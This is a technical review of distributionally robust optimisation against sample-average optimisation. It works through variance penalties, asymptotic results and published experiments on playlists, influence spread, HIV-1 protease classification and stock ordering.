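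Abrupt changes can also occur when the choice is continuous. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives an example in which a shop decides how much stock to order and the adversary picks a demand distribution from a Wasserstein ball. Over a wide range of ball sizes, the robust order equals the sample-average order. For larger balls, it jumps below the smallest observed demand or above the largest, and neither order is sensible.

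### Is lower variance worth anything if only the total matters?

If the chosen bands average 100 plays across 359,000 held-out listeners, the total is 35.9 million plays. Lowering the mean by 0.5% reduces the total by about 180,000 plays. A designer who cares only about the total gains nothing from lower between-user variance, because the total is the same whether the plays are spread evenly or concentrated among a few fans.

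An investor's return next month is a single draw, not an average over 359,000 people, so the variance that cancels out for the music service is a risk to the investor. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) point out that they keep the randomness of the new observation, whereas Lam averages over it before looking at how the result varies. Their measure therefore suits the investor, while Lam's suits the music service.

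Between-sample variance affects the total, but a designer who wants the highest expected total has no reason to accept a lower one to reduce that variance. Doing so makes sense when a shortfall does more harm than an equally large surplus does good, for example if the service would have to close below some number of plays. It is also easier to justify for a choice made only once, because a company that makes a hundred such choices in separate markets can let good and bad luck average out.

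The designer may also have measured the total in the wrong units. If the tenth play of a song matters less to a listener than the first, an even spread is better. Adjusting the values, for instance by using the square root of each play count, accounts for this more directly than hoping that a variance penalty has the right effect. The penalty at ρ = 10 implies that the designer would accept an average about 7 plays lower to reduce the standard deviation from 500 to 450, but this trade-off doesn't take listeners' enjoyment into account.

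Gotoh and colleagues give another reason for wanting low variance: it protects the mean against errors in the assumed distribution. But such errors can raise the mean as well as lower it, so this protection increases the expected total only if the errors are unfavourable on average. In a random sample, the errors are unfavourable on average for a set chosen for its high average, because of the optimizer's curse, but not for a set fixed in advance.

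## Can the robust choice beat the sample average on the population mean?

The robust choice can beat the sample average by a wide margin if the best option is steady and its rivals are noisy, because it penalises noise. That penalty makes the designer less likely to choose the best option if that option is itself noisy.

### Two populations

Suppose a designer observes 1,000 users and must choose one of 101 options. In the first population, one option has a true mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across users, and the other 100 each have a true mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 3. In the second population, one option has a true mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3, and the other 100 each have a true mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Assume the errors in the sample averages are independent and normal, and that the variance formula holds.

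The standard error of the sample average is 3/√1,000, or 0.095, for a noisy option and 0.003 for a steady one. The highest of 100 independent normal errors averages about 2.5 standard errors, so in the first population the best-looking noisy option will have a sample average of about 0.9 + 2.5 × 0.095 = 1.14, well above the steady option's 1.0. Each noisy option's average has a 0.85 probability of staying below 1.0. The chance that all 100 do so is less than one in a million, so sample-average optimisation picks an option with a true mean of 0.9 practically every time.

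At ρ = 10, DRO subtracts 0.141 standard deviations from each option's sample average, which is 0.424 for a noisy option and 0.014 for a steady one. The steady option, with a mean of 1.0, therefore scores 0.986. A noisy option would need a sample average 5.4 standard errors above its true mean to beat that, so DRO picks the steady option practically every time.

In the second population, the noisy option has a sample average of 1.2 on average, and the best-looking steady option has 0.908. Sample-average optimisation misses the noisy option only if that option's sample average is at least 3.1 standard errors too low, which happens in one sample in a thousand. Under DRO, the noisy option scores 1.2 − 0.424 = 0.776 on average, and the best steady one scores 0.894. DRO chooses the noisy option only if its sample average is at least 1.24 standard errors too high, which has a probability of 11%.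 DRO therefore misses the best option in about nine samples out of ten.

| | First population: sample average | First population: DRO | Second population: sample average | Second population: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that lead to the best option | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 11% |
| Held-out mean | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| Standard deviation of the held-out mean across samples | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

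DRO raises the held-out mean by 11% in the first population and lowers it by 22% in the second. It doesn't make results more consistent in either. In the first, sample-average optimisation already gives the same wrong result every time. In the second, DRO's results vary about ten times as much as those of sample-average optimisation.

A noisy option leads in both samples, but the lead is much stronger evidence that the option is better in the second. In the first population, the lead is about 1.5 standard errors, less than the best of 100 options would typically get by luck alone. In the second, it is 3.1 standard errors, and there is only one noisy option. DRO subtracts 4.5 standard errors in both cases because its penalty doesn't depend on the number of noisy options. With a smaller ball (ρ = 2), DRO does better across the two cases, finding the best option in about 87% of samples from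 either population.

### The argument for penalising variance

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from how precisely a sample reveals an option's true loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true loss of a fixed option exceeds its sample average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With a thousand users and δ = 5%, this is 0.039 for every option, however steady or noisy. Maurer and Pontil prove a bound that uses the sample variance $s^2$ (with n − 1 in its denominator):

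$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

For an option with a standard deviation of 0.1, this comes to 0.017, less than half of Hoeffding's figure. For one with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible, it is 0.052, which is worse than Hoeffding's. A textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), describes the loosening of the bound from estimating the variance, instead of knowing it, as relatively small. It is noticeable in this example, because the steady option's bound would be 0.009 if the designer knew the true variance.

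This does not yet show that a designer should prefer the steady option. Maurer and Pontil themselves raise the objection that when two options have the same sample average, the noisier one's average is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, which seems to leave no reason to discard it. They answer with a guarantee on the option the designer chooses.

A decomposition that Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, use makes the reasoning easy to follow. Let R be the true loss, $\tilde R$ the score that the designer minimises, $\hat\theta$ the chosen option and $\theta^\star$ the best one. The chosen option's score is no higher than the best option's, so

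$$R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta^\star)\ \le\ \big[R(\hat\theta)-\tilde R(\hat\theta)\big]+\big[\tilde R(\theta^\star)-R(\theta^\star)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the score overstates the chosen option's population mean, and the second is how much it understates the best option's. If the score is the sample average, the second bracket is ordinary sampling error, but the first contains the optimizer's curse and can be as large as the upward sampling error of the noisiest bad option. A large enough variance penalty offsets this error for every option at once, so the first bracket is at most of order 1/n, but the second then includes the penalty on the best option.

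The guarantee for the penalised choice therefore depends on the variance of the best option but not on the variance of the bad ones. If the best option has no variance, the excess loss is of order 1/n. Maurer and Pontil also describe a case of this kind in which the excess loss of sample-average optimisation falls no faster than 1/√n.

The two populations fit this account. In the first, the penalty on the best option is 0.014, much less than its lead of 0.1 over the rest. In the second, the penalty is 0.424, more than the lead of 0.3, so the guarantee allows DRO to choose any of the inferior options.

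### An example with a faster rate

Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem in which the robust estimator's excess loss falls as log n/n, while the excess loss of the sample-average estimator falls only as 1/√n. For n = 1,000,000 observations, log n/n is about 0.000014 and 1/√n is 0.001.

The task is to estimate a median. Each observation X is −1 or 1 with probability (1 − δ)/2 each, and 0 with probability δ. The designer chooses θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is |θ − X| − |X|. The population loss is δ|θ|, so the best choice is θ = 0. Its loss is zero for every observation and so has no variance.

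Raising θ from 0 towards 1 lowers the loss for every observation at 1 and raises it by the same amount for all the others, so the average loss is linear in θ over this range. Sample-average optimisation therefore chooses θ = 1 if more than half the observations equal 1, and θ = −1 if more than half equal −1. Either mistake raises the population mean loss by δ.

Duchi and Namkoong set δ = 1/√n, which keeps such a majority reasonably likely at every sample size. They show that for n ≥ 20, the sample-average estimator loses at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. With ρ = 3 log n, the robust estimator loses at most (45 log n)/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

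No choice between −1 and 1 can lose more than 1/√n. Because of the constant 45, the theorem's bound of 45 log n/n is larger than that until n reaches about 330,000, so the theorem establishes no advantage for a thousand users, but a direct calculation does. DRO moves away from zero only if the majority at one end is too large for the adversary to overturn. At ρ = 10 and n = 1,000, this requires about 57% of the sample. The expected share at each end is 48.4%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so DRO practically always chooses θ = 0. Sample-average optimisation goes to one end in about 30% of samples and loses 0.032 each time.

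Duchi and Namkoong call the example somewhat contrived, partly because they make the population harder as the sample grows. If δ stays at 0.032 while n rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the sample-average estimator goes wrong in only about 0.2% of samples, and the advantage of DRO almost disappears.

The subtracted |X| suggests another. It is the loss of the best choice, so subtracting it leaves that choice with no variance. A similar subtraction would help DRO in the second population above. If the designer measured every option's value relative to the 1.2 option, that option would be worth zero to every user, and DRO would always choose it. Subtracting the same amount from all of a user's values never changes the sample-average ranking, but it can change DRO's. However, the designer would have to know already which option is best, and would then need neither method.

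Duchi and Namkoong note that the usual penalties on the size of θ, such as those in ridge regression and the lasso, also improve on the sample average in the median problem. These penalties pull θ towards zero, which happens to be the right answer there. If every observation shifts by the same constant, they lose efficiency, while the robust estimate shifts with the data.

In another median example from Duchi and Namkoong, the loss is |θ − X|, where X is B with probability (1 + δ)/2 and −B otherwise. The best choice on average is θ = B, but its loss varies between people, while θ = 0 has a loss of exactly B for everybody. They point out that the sample-average estimator sometimes picks −B, which has an average loss 2δB above the best, whereas the robust estimator almost always avoids that end and so is at most δB above the best.

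The average losses, which they don't compare, favour the sample-average estimator. With n = 1,000, δ = 1/√n and ρ = 10, the robust estimator picks 0 in more than 99.9% of samples and loses 0.032B relative to the best choice. The sample-average estimator picks the right end about 84% of the time, and its average loss is 0.010B. DRO's result varies less from sample to sample, but its average loss is about three times as large.

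### Paying for a large class of options

A general bound on the excess loss usually contains a term C for the complexity of the class of options. Iyengar and colleagues examine when DRO can avoid this term. The table gives their comparison, leaving out constants and logarithms. M is the largest possible loss, V is the variability of the best option's loss, and D is the number of dimensions in the data.

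| Method | Bound on the excess loss |
|---|---|
| Sample average | $\sqrt{M\,R(\theta^\star)\,C/n}$ |
| DRO with a small ball, acting as a penalty | $V\sqrt{C/n}$ |
| DRO with a ball large enough to contain the true distribution | $V\,n^{-1/D}$ |
| DRO around a fitted model | $V\big(\sqrt{C_\Theta/n}+E\big)$ |

The chi-squared ball belongs in the second row. Its guarantee still weakens as complexity grows, but by an amount that depends on how much the best option's loss varies. If losses can reach 100 and the best option's loss has a mean and standard deviation of 1, the first row is ten times as large as the second.

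That compares two upper bounds, and the sample average may do much better than its bound. Duchi and Namkoong derive a similar advantage for linear regression with absolute errors. The leading term of the robust estimator's bound depends only on the size of the noise, while the sample-average estimator's bound also grows with the range of possible predictions. But the population loss in that problem normally curves smoothly around its minimum. When it does, standard large-sample theory gives the sample-average estimator an excess loss of order 1/n, far below the bound.

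DRO removes C only in the third row, where the ball is so large that it probably contains the true distribution. No option's score then makes it look better than it is, however many options there are. But the radius this requires is of order $n^{-1/D}$, where D is the dimension of the data, and with ten dimensions and a thousand users that is still 0.50. Measuring distance by maximum mean discrepancy allows a radius of order 1/√n, but the guarantee then requires the best option's loss to belong to a particular class of smooth functions.

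The fourth row is the method of Iyengar and colleagues, who fit a simple family of distributions to the data and centre the ball on the fitted model. The complexity of that family, $C_\Theta$, replaces the complexity of the options. In one of their examples, the family is the normal distributions with a known covariance and an unknown mean. With ten dimensions of unit variance, $\sqrt{C_\Theta/n}$ is 0.1 for a thousand users. The error from choosing the wrong family, E, doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so the method is most attractive when data are scarce and the model is roughly right. Optimising for the fitted model without a ball would add a term of $M\,E^{3/4}$, so the robustness mainly protects against a wrong model.

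This method differs from the one in the last.fm experiment, because a fitted model gives some probability to kinds of listener nobody observed.

### What happens in large samples

Lam, by contrast, concludes that under smoothness conditions, no method from a broad class that includes DRO improves on sample-average optimisation as the sample becomes large.

The result concerns the gap G between the population loss of the chosen option and that of the best one, which varies from sample to sample. Lam compares whole distributions of G by second-order stochastic dominance. In this case it means that

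$$\mathbb E[u(G_{\text{sample average}})]\ \le\ \mathbb E[u(G_{\text{DRO}})]$$

for every function u that never decreases and never curves downwards. Taking u(G) = G compares the average gaps, and u(G) = G² gives extra weight to large ones. If the inequality holds for all such u, no designer who prefers smaller gaps, and who is neutral or averse to risk, has a reason to choose DRO.

The proof is simplest when the choice is a single number. Sample-average optimisation misses the best setting by about Y/√n, where Y is normal with mean zero. DRO adds a deliberate shift, which for a fixed ρ is also of order 1/√n, say b/√n. If the population loss has curvature H at its minimum, the gap is

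$$G\approx\frac{H}{2n}(Y+b)^2=\frac{H}{2n}\big(Y^2+b^2+2bY\big).$$

The first term is the gap that sample-average optimisation already has. The other two are the bias and between-sample terms from the previous section. Y is symmetric about zero, so DRO adds a guaranteed loss and a random term with no expected gain.

In the earlier playlist example, where a dial mixes widely liked music with a divisive genre, b² is 2ρ and Y has variance 1. At ρ = 10, the expected gap is 21 times as large as under sample-average optimisation. With a thousand listeners, it is 0.0105 instead of 0.0005, or about 1% of the mean instead of 0.05%.

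Shrinking the shift at a different rate doesn't help DRO. If the shift falls faster than 1/√n, DRO and sample-average optimisation behave alike to a first approximation. If it falls more slowly, as it does when ρ grows with log n, the shift eventually dominates the gap and DRO is worse by an increasing factor. Lam extends the result to ordinary regularisation, Wasserstein balls and Bayesian methods.

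This seems to contradict the well-known fact that a suitably chosen penalty in ridge regression can always reduce the average squared error. Lam answers that the reduction is of order 1/n², while the gap is of order 1/n. The penalty also adds a random fluctuation of order $n^{-3/2}$, which in any single sample is much larger than the reduction. For n = 1,000 and constants of 1, the gap is 0.001, the fluctuation 0.00003 and the reduction 0.000001. A designer who cares only about the mean can ignore the fluctuation, but the reduction is still only a thousandth of the gap.

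### Optimism can also win

*A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* is about the small gain that Lam sets aside. Gotoh and colleagues show that a designer with a finite sample can nearly always do slightly better than the sample average, though this may require distributionally optimistic optimisation. In that method, the weights move in the designer's favour, which corresponds to a negative value of the paper's robustness parameter δ.

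Their expansion of the held-out mean, from the previous section, has a loss of aδ²/2 from the deliberate bias and a term Jδ/(2n) from the change in sampling error. Near δ = 0 the second term is the larger of the two. A little pessimism therefore raises the mean if J is positive, and a little optimism raises it if J is negative. The best value and the resulting gain are

$$\delta=\frac{J}{2na},\qquad \text{gain}=\frac{J^2}{8n^2a}.$$

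(Gotoh and colleagues report a gain twice this size, which leaves out the loss from the bias.) When the reward is quadratic in the decision, J is positive exactly when DRO makes the choice itself vary less from sample to sample.

The playlist dial is one such case, with J = 2 and a = 1. For a thousand listeners, the best δ is 0.001, which corresponds to ρ = 0.0005 and raises the held-out mean by 0.0000005. At ρ = 10, the ball is 20,000 times as large as measured by ρ, and the bias lowers the held-out mean far more than the reduction in sampling error raises it.

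Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a shop that buys stock for 9 and sells it for 10. Demand is usually a little above 250 but falls well below it one time in ten. They simulated 5,000 data sets of 30 observations each. Every level of pessimism lowered the average reward, while the best level of optimism raised it from 189 to 193.

These figures can't both be exact. With the stated prices and demand, the best order is 250 units, which earns about 191 on average, so no method could reach 193. Both simulated averages are probably a few units too high, and the difference between them is more informative. That difference, about 2%, isn't typical of the cases the theorem covers, because the theorem assumes a smooth reward and the shop's reward has a kink where stock equals demand.

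A small amount of optimism raises the variance of the reward by about as much as the same amount of pessimism would lower it. Gotoh and colleagues treat that variance as a measure of how sensitive the expected reward is to errors in the assumed distribution, so the optimistic choice is always less robust than the sample-average one.

The designer must also find out whether to be optimistic or pessimistic. In the shop example, the bootstrap chose correctly between the two in 49% of data sets with 15 observations and 88% of those with 30. A designer who wrongly chooses optimism gets a lower mean and a higher variance.

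### How the results fit together

Gotoh and colleagues explain why their result doesn't contradict Lam's. Lam studies the leading term of the gap in large samples, while they study a smaller term that matters, if at all, in moderate ones. Lam's expansion also assumes that robustness doesn't change how much the choice varies between samples. Gotoh and colleagues' gain comes mainly from changing that variation, but the change makes no difference in the large-sample limit.

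Duchi and Namkoong's faster rate falls outside Lam's theorem for a different reason: their population loss, δ|θ|, has a sharp point at its minimum. Lam lists their example among those excluded by the theorem's smoothness conditions. Duchi and Namkoong accept that DRO can't always do better than the sample average. They describe ordinary least squares as essentially optimal for linear regression when the model is correct and the noise is normal.

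A choice among separate options has no smooth peak, so Lam's argument doesn't apply directly. Still, neither method keeps an advantage as the sample grows, because both eventually identify the best option. The table shows how often each method picks it in the two populations above, with ρ = 10.

| Users observed | First population: sample average | First population: DRO | Second population: sample average | Second population: DRO |
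|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The methods differ most when the standard errors of the noisy options are about as large as the true differences between options, or larger. With a small sample, DRO can therefore do better than the sample average, but it can equally do worse, depending on whether the noisy options that look good really are good.

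For the music service, this comes down to how sets of bands differ. Suppose everyone who likes a set plays it m times and everyone else never plays it. If a share q of the sample likes the set, its sample average is mq, and at ρ = 10 its DRO score is

$$m\big(q-0.141\sqrt{q(1-q)}\big)$$

as long as at least 20 of the thousand listeners like it. This score rises with q. If m is the same for every set, both methods rank the sets in the same order and choose the same one, even though the more popular sets may have more variance.

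The methods disagree only when plays per fan differ between sets. A set that 30% of listeners play 100 times and a set that 3% of listeners play 1,000 times both average 30 plays. Their DRO scores are 23.5 and 5.9, and the niche set would need an average of about 120 plays to match the first set's score. DRO raises the held-out mean if niche sets' high sample averages come mostly from a few fans who happened to be sampled, and lowers it if those sets' fans are as common in the population as in the sample.

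## Do other small-sample experiments show the same pattern?

Most other published comparisons also favour DRO on held-out data, but several of their largest gains are on rare cases rather than in average performance. In two classification problems, DRO made fewer mistakes but its average held-out loss rose. Exact calculations for simple problems show that DRO can improve average performance, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

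### Influence spread on a network of political blogs

In their other experiment, Staib and colleagues studied how messages spread through a network of 1,490 political blogs. The designer picks ten blogs, called seeds, to start a message and wants it to reach as many others as possible. Each sample is a random draw of which links between blogs pass the message on, and $f_i(S)$ is the number of blogs that the seeds S reach in draw i. These draws take the place of the listeners.

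In 90% of draws, each link works with a probability of 10%. In the other 10%, which represent messages that people seldom share, the probability is 2.5%. Both methods chose their seeds using 20 draws and were tested on 3,000 new ones. Twenty draws is very few for this problem, since the best general bound that Staib and colleagues know of would require about 10,000 to estimate the spread to within 1% of the network, ignoring constants and the confidence level.

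A sample of 20 contains two low-spread draws on average, and none 12% of the time. These draws have little influence on the sample average because they are rare and the message reaches few blogs in them. The adversary gives them extra weight because of this low reach. Staib and colleagues don't state ρ for this experiment in the main text. At ρ = 10, the value they used for last.fm, two low-spread draws would together receive about 40% of the weight instead of 10%.

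DRO achieved a higher average spread than sample-average optimisation on the test draws, and reached over 40% more blogs in the low-spread draws. When low-spread draws were more common, sample-average optimisation did almost as well in them as DRO. The variance of the spread on the test set was 25–40% lower with DRO. DRO's advantage was greatest with the fewest training draws.

A 40% gain in low-spread draws can add very little to the average. Suppose one draw in ten is low-spread, and ten seeds reach 50 blogs in that draw and 400 in each of the others. A 40% gain in the low-spread draw is 20 blogs, which raises the average of 365 by only two. Losing three blogs in each high-spread draw would more than cancel that. The plotted average did rise, but we can't tell from the 40% figure by how much.

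The result also depends on the rare draws being the bad ones. If one message in ten spread widely and the rest hardly spread at all, the adversary would reduce the weight of the widely shared messages. Removing two of 20 draws requires a ρ of only 1.1, so at ρ = 10 DRO could give those messages no weight, even if they accounted for most of the average.

### A simulation with a steady best option

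The first of the three experiments by Duchi and Namkoong is a simulation in which the designer estimates a list of 50 numbers, v. The loss from choosing θ is

$$\ell(\theta,X)=\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+X^\top(\theta-v),$$

where each of the 50 entries of X is B or −B with equal probability. X averages zero, so the best choice is θ = v. Its loss is zero for every observation, so it also has no variance. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this setting favours their method.

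They set ρ by their formula for a 5% failure probability. For 100 observations with B = 1, this gives a ρ of about 600 and a penalty of about 3.5 standard deviations of the loss. They repeated each comparison 1,200 times.

| Observations (B = 1) | Mean loss: sample average | Mean loss: DRO | Between-sample variance: sample average | Between-sample variance: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0420 | 0.0076 | 0.000071 | 0.000011 |
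| 500 | 0.0084 | below $10^{-12}$ | 0.0000028 | below $10^{-23}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.0042 | below $10^{-17}$ | 0.0000007 | below $10^{-32}$ |

At 100 observations, DRO lowers the mean loss by 82% and the between-sample variance by 85%. The lower variance is relevant to a criticism Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus make in *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014), that with moderate samples, a small change in the data can greatly change the sample-average solution.

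DRO does so well here because it can find v exactly. Write θ = v + u. Under weights p, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12\|u\|^2+\Big(\sum_i p_iX_i\Big)^{\!\top}u.$$

If some weights in the ball make the sum in brackets zero, the worst case is at least ½‖u‖², so u = 0 is optimal. J. G. Wendel's 1962 theorem implies that such weights exist in only about half of all samples of 100 observations with 50 numbers each. With 500 observations they almost always exist, and the tiny remaining loss is probably numerical error in the solver.

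The reported losses don't match the stated design. The solution from sample-average optimisation differs from v by the sample mean of X, so its expected loss should be 25B²/n, or 0.25 for 100 observations. The reported loss of 0.042 is about a sixth of that, which suggests that the simulated noise was weaker than described. Weaker noise would affect both methods and would not change which one did better.

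### Rare classes in two classification problems

Duchi and Namkoong's second experiment uses real data on whether HIV-1 protease, an enzyme, cuts a given string of amino acids. The enzyme cuts 1,360 of the 6,590 strings, and each string has 50,960 features. In each of 50 runs, they trained a classifier on nine tenths of the strings and tested it on the other 659.

Both methods used the logistic loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct answer a high probability. They also used the same limit on the size of the classifier's parameters.

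| | Sample average | ρ = 100 | ρ = 1,000 | ρ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out logistic loss | 0.171 | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.303 |
| Held-out errors, all strings | 6.39% | 5.92% | 5.92% | 5.67% |
| Held-out errors, rare class (cut) | 18.79% | 17.04% | 16.33% | 14.65% |
| Held-out errors, common class (not cut) | 3.17% | 3.02% | 3.20% | 3.32% |
| Training errors, all strings | 5.52% | 4.99% | 4.50% | 2.39% |

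At ρ = 10,000, DRO makes about six fewer mistakes on the rare class in each test set and one more on the common class. At ρ = 100, it makes fewer on both. Duchi and Namkoong call the increase on the common class insignificant and note that results vary a lot between test sets of this size.

However, DRO raises the held-out logistic loss by 78%. Both methods optimise this loss, so DRO does worse on the population mean of the loss it is trained on, even though it does better on a different measure. Duchi and Namkoong say they can't explain this.

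One possible explanation is that the logistic loss also depends on confidence. A correct answer has a loss of 0.05 if the model gives it a probability of 95%, and 0.29 if the model gives it 75%. The model trained with DRO may have become less confident about many easy strings while getting more of the hard ones right.

DRO also did not reduce overfitting as measured by error rate, since the gap between training and held-out error grew from 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. DRO fitted the hard training examples much better, and part of that improvement carried over to new strings.

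DRO's advantage also depends on the limit on the parameters. Duchi and Namkoong describe the limit in the table as fairly stringent. DRO beat sample-average optimisation under that limit and most of the others they tried, but not under the loosest. A designer might therefore have got much of the benefit by loosening the limit instead of using DRO.

In the third experiment, Duchi and Namkoong classified 804,414 Reuters news articles into four categories. An article can belong to more than one category. They trained on a tenth of the articles, about 80,000, and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times. Economics is the rarest category, with 15% of the articles.

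Recall is the share of a category's articles that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the articles it puts in the category that actually belong there. At ρ = 100,000, recall for Economics rose from 67.6% to 76.8%, and precision fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. For every 1,000 Economics articles, DRO found 92 more and wrongly labelled about 36 more articles as Economics.

Recall for the more common categories rose by about two to three percentage points. Their precision stayed the same or rose slightly, but at ρ = 1,000,000 the precision for Economics fell to 74.8%. As with the HIV data, the average logistic loss increased even where classification improved.

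This experiment provides little evidence about small samples, because there was hardly any overfitting to correct. Under sample-average optimisation, recall for Economics was 67.5% on the training articles and 67.6% on the held-out ones. DRO raised recall to 76.8% on both sets by giving hard articles more weight.

A simpler way to find more Economics articles is to apply the label at a lower predicted probability. Duchi and Namkoong don't compare DRO with this adjustment.

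### A target in place of a radius

Long, Sim and Zhou proposed a related method, robust satisficing, in 2023. The designer sets an acceptable expected loss τ and chooses the option whose loss rises least above τ as the distribution moves away from the sample. Formally, the method finds the option x with the smallest k ≥ 0 such that

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,\xi)]\ \le\ \tau+k\,d(P,\hat P_n)\qquad\text{for every distribution }P,$$

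where $\hat P_n$ is the sample, ξ is an observation and d is a distance between distributions. A common choice is τ = (1 + ε) times the lowest average loss on the sample. A music service could similarly decide to accept a sample average up to 5% below the best, and then pick the least fragile set of bands that meets this target. Most designers would find the 5% easier to interpret than a value of ρ.

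Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, tested robust satisficing on simulated regression data with ten features, drawing the training and test data from the same population. It had a lower squared error than sample-average optimisation in the smaller samples, but the advantage shrank as the sample grew. A larger ε also worked better in the smaller samples. The paper presents these results only as a plot and does not report the variance.

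Their distance is a version of the Wasserstein distance in which features can move but outcomes can't. With it, and with the absolute error as the loss, robust satisficing chooses the smallest coefficients that meet the target. The corresponding DRO problem is

$$\min_x\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-u_i^\top x|+r\|x\|_2,$$

where $u_i$ holds the features, $y_i$ is the outcome and r is the radius. Each value of ε corresponds to some r, so both methods can reach the same answers. Both penalise the size of the coefficients, not the variance of the loss across users, so this experiment mainly supports shrinking noisy regression coefficients.

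Li and colleagues also compared how precisely the designer must tune DRO and robust satisficing. In this test, the true coefficients were 10% smaller in the target population than in the training population, which favours any method that shrinks them. At their best settings, the two methods had about the same error. DRO did best at a radius of about 0.215 and lost its advantage over sample-average optimisation at 0.24, so a radius 12% too large cancelled the gain. Robust satisficing did best at an ε of about 0.285 and kept its advantage up to 0.4.

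The target helps explain this tolerance because it keeps the method's average loss on the sample from exceeding the best possible by more than the fraction ε, however cautious the method is. DRO has no such limit, and a large enough radius can push every coefficient to zero.

### The value of robustification

Philpott (2022), in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*, gives a direct measure of what DRO does to the held-out mean. If $\bar c(x)$ is the true expected cost of a decision, $x_0$ the sample-average decision and $x_\delta$ the DRO decision with radius δ, the value of robustification is

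$$\mathbb E\big[\bar c(x_0)-\bar c(x_\delta)\big],$$

averaged over random samples. It is positive when DRO lowers the expected cost. The talk draws on joint work with Eddie Anderson and Dominic Keehan. Anderson and Philpott (2021), in *Improving sample average approximation using distributional robustness*, derive conditions for an improvement when costs are quadratic and the designer can choose any value. These are mathematical results, not tests on data, so they can give the sign of the effect exactly.

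For quadratic costs, Philpott shows that the value is half the reduction in how much the decision varies between samples, minus the increase in cost from bias.

Suppose a firm must choose its output x before it knows the price z, and its net cost is ½x² − zx. The best output equals the average price. Philpott uses a total-variation ball, in which the adversary can move a total weight of δ/2 between observations. It moves that weight from the highest observed price to the lowest. If $\bar z$ is the sample's average price and R the gap between its highest and lowest prices, the value of robustification is

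$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar z,R)-\frac{\delta^2}{8}\,\mathbb E[R^2].$$

When prices are symmetric about their mean, the covariance is zero, so DRO raises the expected cost at every radius. When prices have a long upper tail, samples with one very high price have a high average and a wide range, so the covariance is positive. A small radius then lowers the expected cost, because DRO gives less weight to the outlier that made the average too high, much as it gives less weight to obsessive listeners.

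The formula shows that the gain can be small and that a designer can easily choose too large a radius. Suppose the firm observes ten prices from an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. The best radius, δ = 0.06, removes about 8% of the cost that sampling error adds to the sample-average decision. At δ = 0.12 there is no gain, and at δ = 0.2 the added cost is 39% higher than without DRO. If the ten prices instead come from a uniform distribution between zero and a maximum, even δ = 0.06 raises the added cost by about 7%.

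The choice of ball can matter just as much. Suppose the designer wants to estimate a mean and measures loss by squared error. With a Wasserstein ball based on squared distances, DRO gives the sample average at every radius, so it does no better than average-case optimisation. With a large total-variation ball, DRO gives the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. For 100 observations drawn from a uniform distribution, Philpott estimates that using the midpoint removes about 15/16 of the loss due to sampling error. For 100 observations drawn from a normal distribution, it does far worse than the sample average, with about nine times the variance.

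### Comparing the experiments

The table includes the last.fm experiment and the portfolio and stock-ordering problems from earlier sections.

| Experiment | Training sample | Choice of radius | Held-out average with DRO | Variance with DRO | Who or what gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last.fm (Staib and colleagues) | 1,000 listeners | ρ = 10 | Better, especially for few bands | Lower | The average unseen listener |
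| Influence spread (Staib and colleagues) | 20 draws | Not stated in the main text | Better | 25–40% lower | Low-spread draws, by over 40% |
| Simulation (Duchi and Namkoong) | 100 to 10,000 | Formula | Loss 82% lower at n = 100, B = 1 | 85% lower at n = 100, B = 1 | Every case tested |
| HIV-1 (Duchi and Namkoong) | 5,931 strings | Several values | Loss 3–78% higher, fewer errors | Not reported | The rare class |
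| Reuters (Duchi and Namkoong) | About 80,000 articles | Several values | Loss higher, better classification up to ρ = 100,000 | Not reported | Mainly Economics |
| Regression, robust satisficing (Li and colleagues) | Several sizes | Several targets | Better in small samples | Not reported | The smaller samples |
| Portfolio (Gotoh, Kim and Lim's calibration paper) | 50 months | Bootstrap, δ = 3 | Utility 0.07% lower | 42% lower | Investors who want steadier returns |
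| Stock ordering (Gotoh and colleagues) | 30 observations | Many values | Worse at every level | Lower | Nobody on average |

These experiments sample very different things, so their sample sizes aren't directly comparable. Twenty draws is a small sample for a network of 1,490 blogs, as is 5,931 strings for 50,960 features. But 80,000 news articles were enough to make training and held-out results almost identical.

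A count of wins is also limited evidence because some of the problems have features that help DRO. Staib and colleagues built a rare, low-value case into the influence experiment, and Duchi and Namkoong gave the best option in their simulation no variance. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a new method when it beats the old one. Gotoh and colleagues observe that researchers count DRO as successful when it achieves a higher held-out mean, and add in a footnote that modest improvements in this mean may have affected some publication decisions.

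Tuning the radius can also bias a comparison. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) reports that DRO performs better on average, and varies less, than optimising the sample average in problems where the designer makes a series of decisions. A second comparison adds another risk-averse method, and the researchers tuned both it and DRO for the best out-of-sample performance. A designer can't do that, because they don't have results on unseen users when they choose the settings.

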